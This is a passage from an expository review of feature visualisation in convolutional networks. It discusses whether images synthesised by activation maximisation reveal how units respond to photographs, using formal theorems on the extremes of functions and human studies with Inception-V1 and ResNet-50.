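This objection narrows the conclusion but does not refute the argument, because Olah and colleagues also want to explain responses to photographs. They describe the images produced by unrestricted optimisation as adversarial examples, which are interesting but which researchers have to get past to understand how networks work in real life. If the other two premises hold, the synthesised images do not serve their makers' purpose, although they may still show how a unit responds to unusual inputs.

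### Causes and accompanying features

The second premise conflicts with the main argument for using optimisation. According to Olah and colleagues, optimisation separates the features that cause a unit to respond from features that merely occur alongside them. An image containing only the causes would lack much of what photographs contain, so the network ought to process it differently. One such image is the picture of bare grass for the unit that responds to grass in a network trained on cows in pastures.

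A weaker premise avoids this problem. It requires that the earlier units that cause the response to photographs also cause the response to the image, even if the network responds differently in other respects. Bare grass meets this condition. A checkerboard that drives unit U through B does not, because photographs drive U through A. Low path similarity is only indirect evidence for an argument based on this premise, because the measure also counts units that have no effect on the response.

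Gradient ascent can separate the causes of a unit's response from features that only accompany them, but some of the causes it finds may never occur in photographs. It can discard the cow, because a cow does not raise the activation of the grass unit. It can keep a checkerboard that no photograph contains, because the checkerboard does cause U to respond.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off among synthesis methods, which they place on a scale according to how strongly they restrict the image. Weak restrictions avoid misleading correlations, but the resulting images have less connection to real use. As the restrictions get stronger, the images become more realistic and the risk of misleading correlations grows. Photographs are at the most restricted end of the scale.

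### Which synthesised images the argument covers

The third premise rests on measurements of class units in Inception-V1, so applying it to channels in the middle of a network is an extrapolation. It also concerns only conventional synthesised images. Accentuated photographs score above the same-class baseline, so the argument does not count against them.

Despite the strong conclusion, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend conventional synthesised images for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They advise researchers always to combine these images with other methods, including photographs.

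In an example from *Feature Visualization*, the image synthesised for one channel had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images, adding a term to the objective that pushed them to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Because the photographs tested the hypothesis, the conclusion does not depend on the network processing the synthesised images naturally.

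### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that does not depend on path similarity. They suppose that activation maximisation works perfectly, finding the image that activates a unit most, and that a second search finds the image that activates it least. They then ask what can be inferred from these two images about the unit's response to any other image.

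Let $f$ give the unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for each image $x$ whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. The two searches return

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}),$$

which are the two images and their activations. A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of $f$ for every image. It could be a formula or a person looking at the pictures. Its error, $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$, is the largest difference between the predicted and the true activation over all images.

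Here are two units that look at a single pixel:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, $f_1$ runs flat along the bottom to the middle and then climbs to 1, while $f_2$ climbs to 1 by the middle and then runs flat along the top. Suppose the searches return a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$ for both. (A search could also stop elsewhere on a flat part. Tilting the flat parts slightly would rule this out and change the values at $x = 0.5$ only to, say, 0.01 and 0.99.)

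Someone who knows only the extremes must predict the same value for both units. At $x = 0.5$, a prediction of $p$ is off by $p$ for $f_1$ and by $1 - p$ for $f_2$, so it is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

**Proposition 1.** There is a decoder whose error is never more than half the unit's range. For every $f$,

$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This decoder predicts the activation halfway between the minimum and the maximum for every image. It does not use the two pictures at all.

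**Theorem 1.** No decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every unit $f$ in the class of functions under study, the class contains a unit $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

**Theorem 2.** No decoder can even guarantee to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let $m$ be the activation halfway between them, and let $\mathbf{1}$ stand for 1 if the condition in its subscript is true and 0 otherwise. For every $D$ and $f$ there is again an $f'$ in the class with the same extremes and

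$$\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m} \rVert_\infty \ge \mathbf{1}_{f_{\max} \ne f_{\min}}.$$

Unless the unit is constant, the decoder puts at least one image on the wrong side of $m$. In the example, $m$ is 0.5, and at $x = 0.5$ one unit's response is below $m$ and the other's is above $m$.

Judging a decoder by its average error over all images instead of by its worst image would not solve the problem, because one unit could stay near 0 until just before $x = 1$ while another jumped almost to 1 just after $x = 0$.

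### Which functions escape

The more one knows about a unit beforehand, the more its extremes reveal. Geirhos and colleagues work through a list of assumptions:

| Known about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It belongs to a neural network | no | no |
| The network was trained to minimise its average error | no | no |
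| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping straight pieces) | no | no |
| It is monotonic (it never falls, or never rises) | no | no |
| It is convex | no | no |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
| It is affine, with several inputs | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

The units $f_1$ and $f_2$ account for the rows up to "monotonic". Neither ever decreases, each consists of two straight pieces, and a small network can compute either. Each also fits some set of training data better than any other function does.

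A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Convexity rules out $f_2$ but leaves $f_1$ and the line $f(x) = x$, which differ by 0.5 at the middle. A decoder must therefore be wrong about one of them by at least 0.25, a quarter of the range instead of half. At $x = 0.6$, $f_1$ is 0.2 and the line is 0.6, so the decoder still cannot tell which extreme the value is closer to.

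A limit on the slope can make the extremes much more informative. If the activation cannot change by more than 1 when $x$ changes by 1, only the straight line gets from 0 to 1, so the extremes determine the whole function. With a limit of 1.5, the activation at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. With a limit of 2, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both possible again. Geirhos and colleagues point out that robust networks tend to have lower limits, so synthesised images should be more reliable for them. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so their limit is probably too high to be useful.

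An affine unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, two points determine the line. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the lowest and highest points don't determine the function. Both $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Fixing the norm of the image removes this ambiguity, as it does for first-layer filters, so the difficulty begins with the units above them.

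### Worst cases and trained units

The theorems prove that a misleading unit exists, but training might rarely produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. They concede that the likelihood of learning them may depend on the training data. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which kinds of networks tend to result from training, which they leave as an open problem.

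Their reply makes it hard to dismiss the counterexamples as anomalies, but it does not show that units in trained networks behave this way on photographs. Someone can alter a trained network so that its responses to synthesised images are unrelated to its responses to photographs, but doing so takes deliberate work.

The theorems' limits apply equally to top-activating photographs. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly, even close to those points. Photographs have an advantage over synthesised inputs only if one also examines photographs below the top of the ranking. For example, a single measurement at $x = 0.5$ distinguishes $f_1$ from $f_2$. But if nothing else is known about a function, no finite number of measurements determines its values between the measured points.

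### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Tests with people give some evidence of how often trained units are misleading. Borowski and colleagues showed participants reference images for a channel of Inception-V1, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated the channel strongly.

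In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were synthesised and 92% when they were photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On correct trials, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthesised references and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating reference, it was 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, it also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or picked ones whose synthesised images looked easy to interpret.

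The comparison may favour photographs, because participants could match one strongly activating photograph to another without working out what the channel responds to. Borowski and colleagues answer that the purpose of such explanations is to predict responses to natural images. This justifies the comparison but does not explain why photographs did better. They also designed the test to maximise performance, so people would probably score lower on photographs with less extreme activations.

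Geirhos and colleagues explain that an accuracy of 82% is consistent with Theorem 2. A person's way of reading the images can work for one unit and fail for another with the same extremes, and the person currently cannot know in advance which kind of unit it is. Still, people should have done worse on randomly chosen channels if misleading units were common in trained networks. The result therefore suggests that such units are fairly rare in Inception-V1, at least when the choice is between two extreme photographs.

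### Straighter optimisation paths

If simple functions are easier to predict from their peaks, people should do better on simpler units. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using existing data on how well people could tell strongly from weakly activating images with the help of synthesised ones. They measured each unit's simplicity as follows:

1. Start from one of the unit's 20 top-activating photographs and run activation maximisation for 512 steps.
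2. Record the direction of the gradient at each step.
3. Measure the angle between each gradient and the next.
4. Repeat for the other photographs and average the angles.

An affine unit has the same gradient everywhere, so all its angles would be zero. In the real units, smaller angles at the start of the path went with higher human accuracy (Spearman correlation −0.36, p = 0.001).

The effect is modest, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 13% of the variance in the ranks. The correlation weakened when the average included later steps. A second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line between the photograph and the finished image, had a correlation of only 0.02 with human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The early steps are closest to photographs, so it may help people if a unit behaves simply near photographs, whatever it does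 further away.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

People can correctly predict a unit's response without knowing what causes it. If a unit responds to grass, someone who has seen it activated only by photographs of cows on grass may think it responds to cows. They will still correctly expect another such photograph to activate it. Covering the cow or the grass would reveal the mistake.

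Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran a test of this kind. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was where it left the activation lowest, and in the other where it left it highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that they thought activated the channel more. The main comparison had 50 crowdworkers in each of five groups:

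| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Every group with references did significantly better than the group without, but the kind of reference made no significant difference. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so carelessness among the crowdworkers does not explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. Choosing the copy with the main object less covered gave 63%, as did choosing the copy where the square hid the area with less contrast.

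If optimisation showed people the causes of a response more clearly than photographs do, synthesised images should have had a clear advantage here, but there is no sign of one. The test could have missed a small advantage, because the margin of error was about 4 percentage points and a large square often covers several features at once.

### Tests of newer synthesised images

*Feature Accentuation* reports a harder test on 50 units from the seventh Inception module. The aim was to explain why a unit responded strongly to a photograph crop that looked quite unlike its top-activating crop. Participants chose between two other crops, both similar to the crop being explained, only one of which activated the unit. Separate groups of 97 or 98 people saw an accentuated version of the crop being explained, the top-activating crop, or no explanation.

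Participants were right 58.4% of the time with the accentuated version, 55.9% with the top-activating crop and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper's p-value of 0.021 for the advantage of accentuation is hard to reconcile with its reported standard errors, which are about 5 percentage points for each average, twice the 2.5-point difference between the two kinds of explanation. Accentuated images may be slightly more helpful than crops, but this test does not establish it.

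The main human study in *VITAL* had 58 participants and three parts:

- **Matching a word:** participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images synthesised for ten classes fitted the class names.
- **Matching photographs:** they rated how well images synthesised for ten intermediate units fitted the photograph crops that most activated those units.
- **Naming:** they described synthesised images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name.

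VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as those from the other methods, and descriptions of them were closer to the correct names. These results show that people recognise the images more easily, but participants never had to predict what the network would do. The description result is also close to what VITAL optimises, since it builds its images to match activations from a unit's top photograph patches.

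A smaller study with 42 people did test prediction, using the covered-square test on nine intermediate units of ResNet-50. Participants were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL's images, 88.89% with MACO's and 87.30% with conventional Fourier images. If each person answered three questions per method, these percentages are 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers.

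All three scores are far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found, possibly because the questions were easier. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer report no results for photographs or for answers without references, so it is unclear how much any of the images helped.

### Usefulness to people and similarity of responses

Synthesised images helped less than photographs in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that unnatural processing may explain this, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Synthesised images did no worse than photographs in the covered-square test, which used the same network and method of synthesis, so their usefulness must also depend on the task.

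Path similarity does not involve people, whereas the usefulness of an image depends on what a person can see in it and infer from it. A card with the word "ear" on it would tell someone what an ear detector responds to, although the network would respond quite differently to the card and to an ear. Conversely, model metamers matched to a photograph in a late layer produce nearly the same responses there as the photograph, but people usually cannot recognise them.

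A link between path similarity and human accuracy is still plausible. An image full of features that photographs lack may both disturb the network's middle layers and confuse a person. One could test this by measuring both for the same units, with conventional, accentuated and VITAL images as references. The test in *Feature Accentuation* was similar, but no group saw conventional synthesised images.
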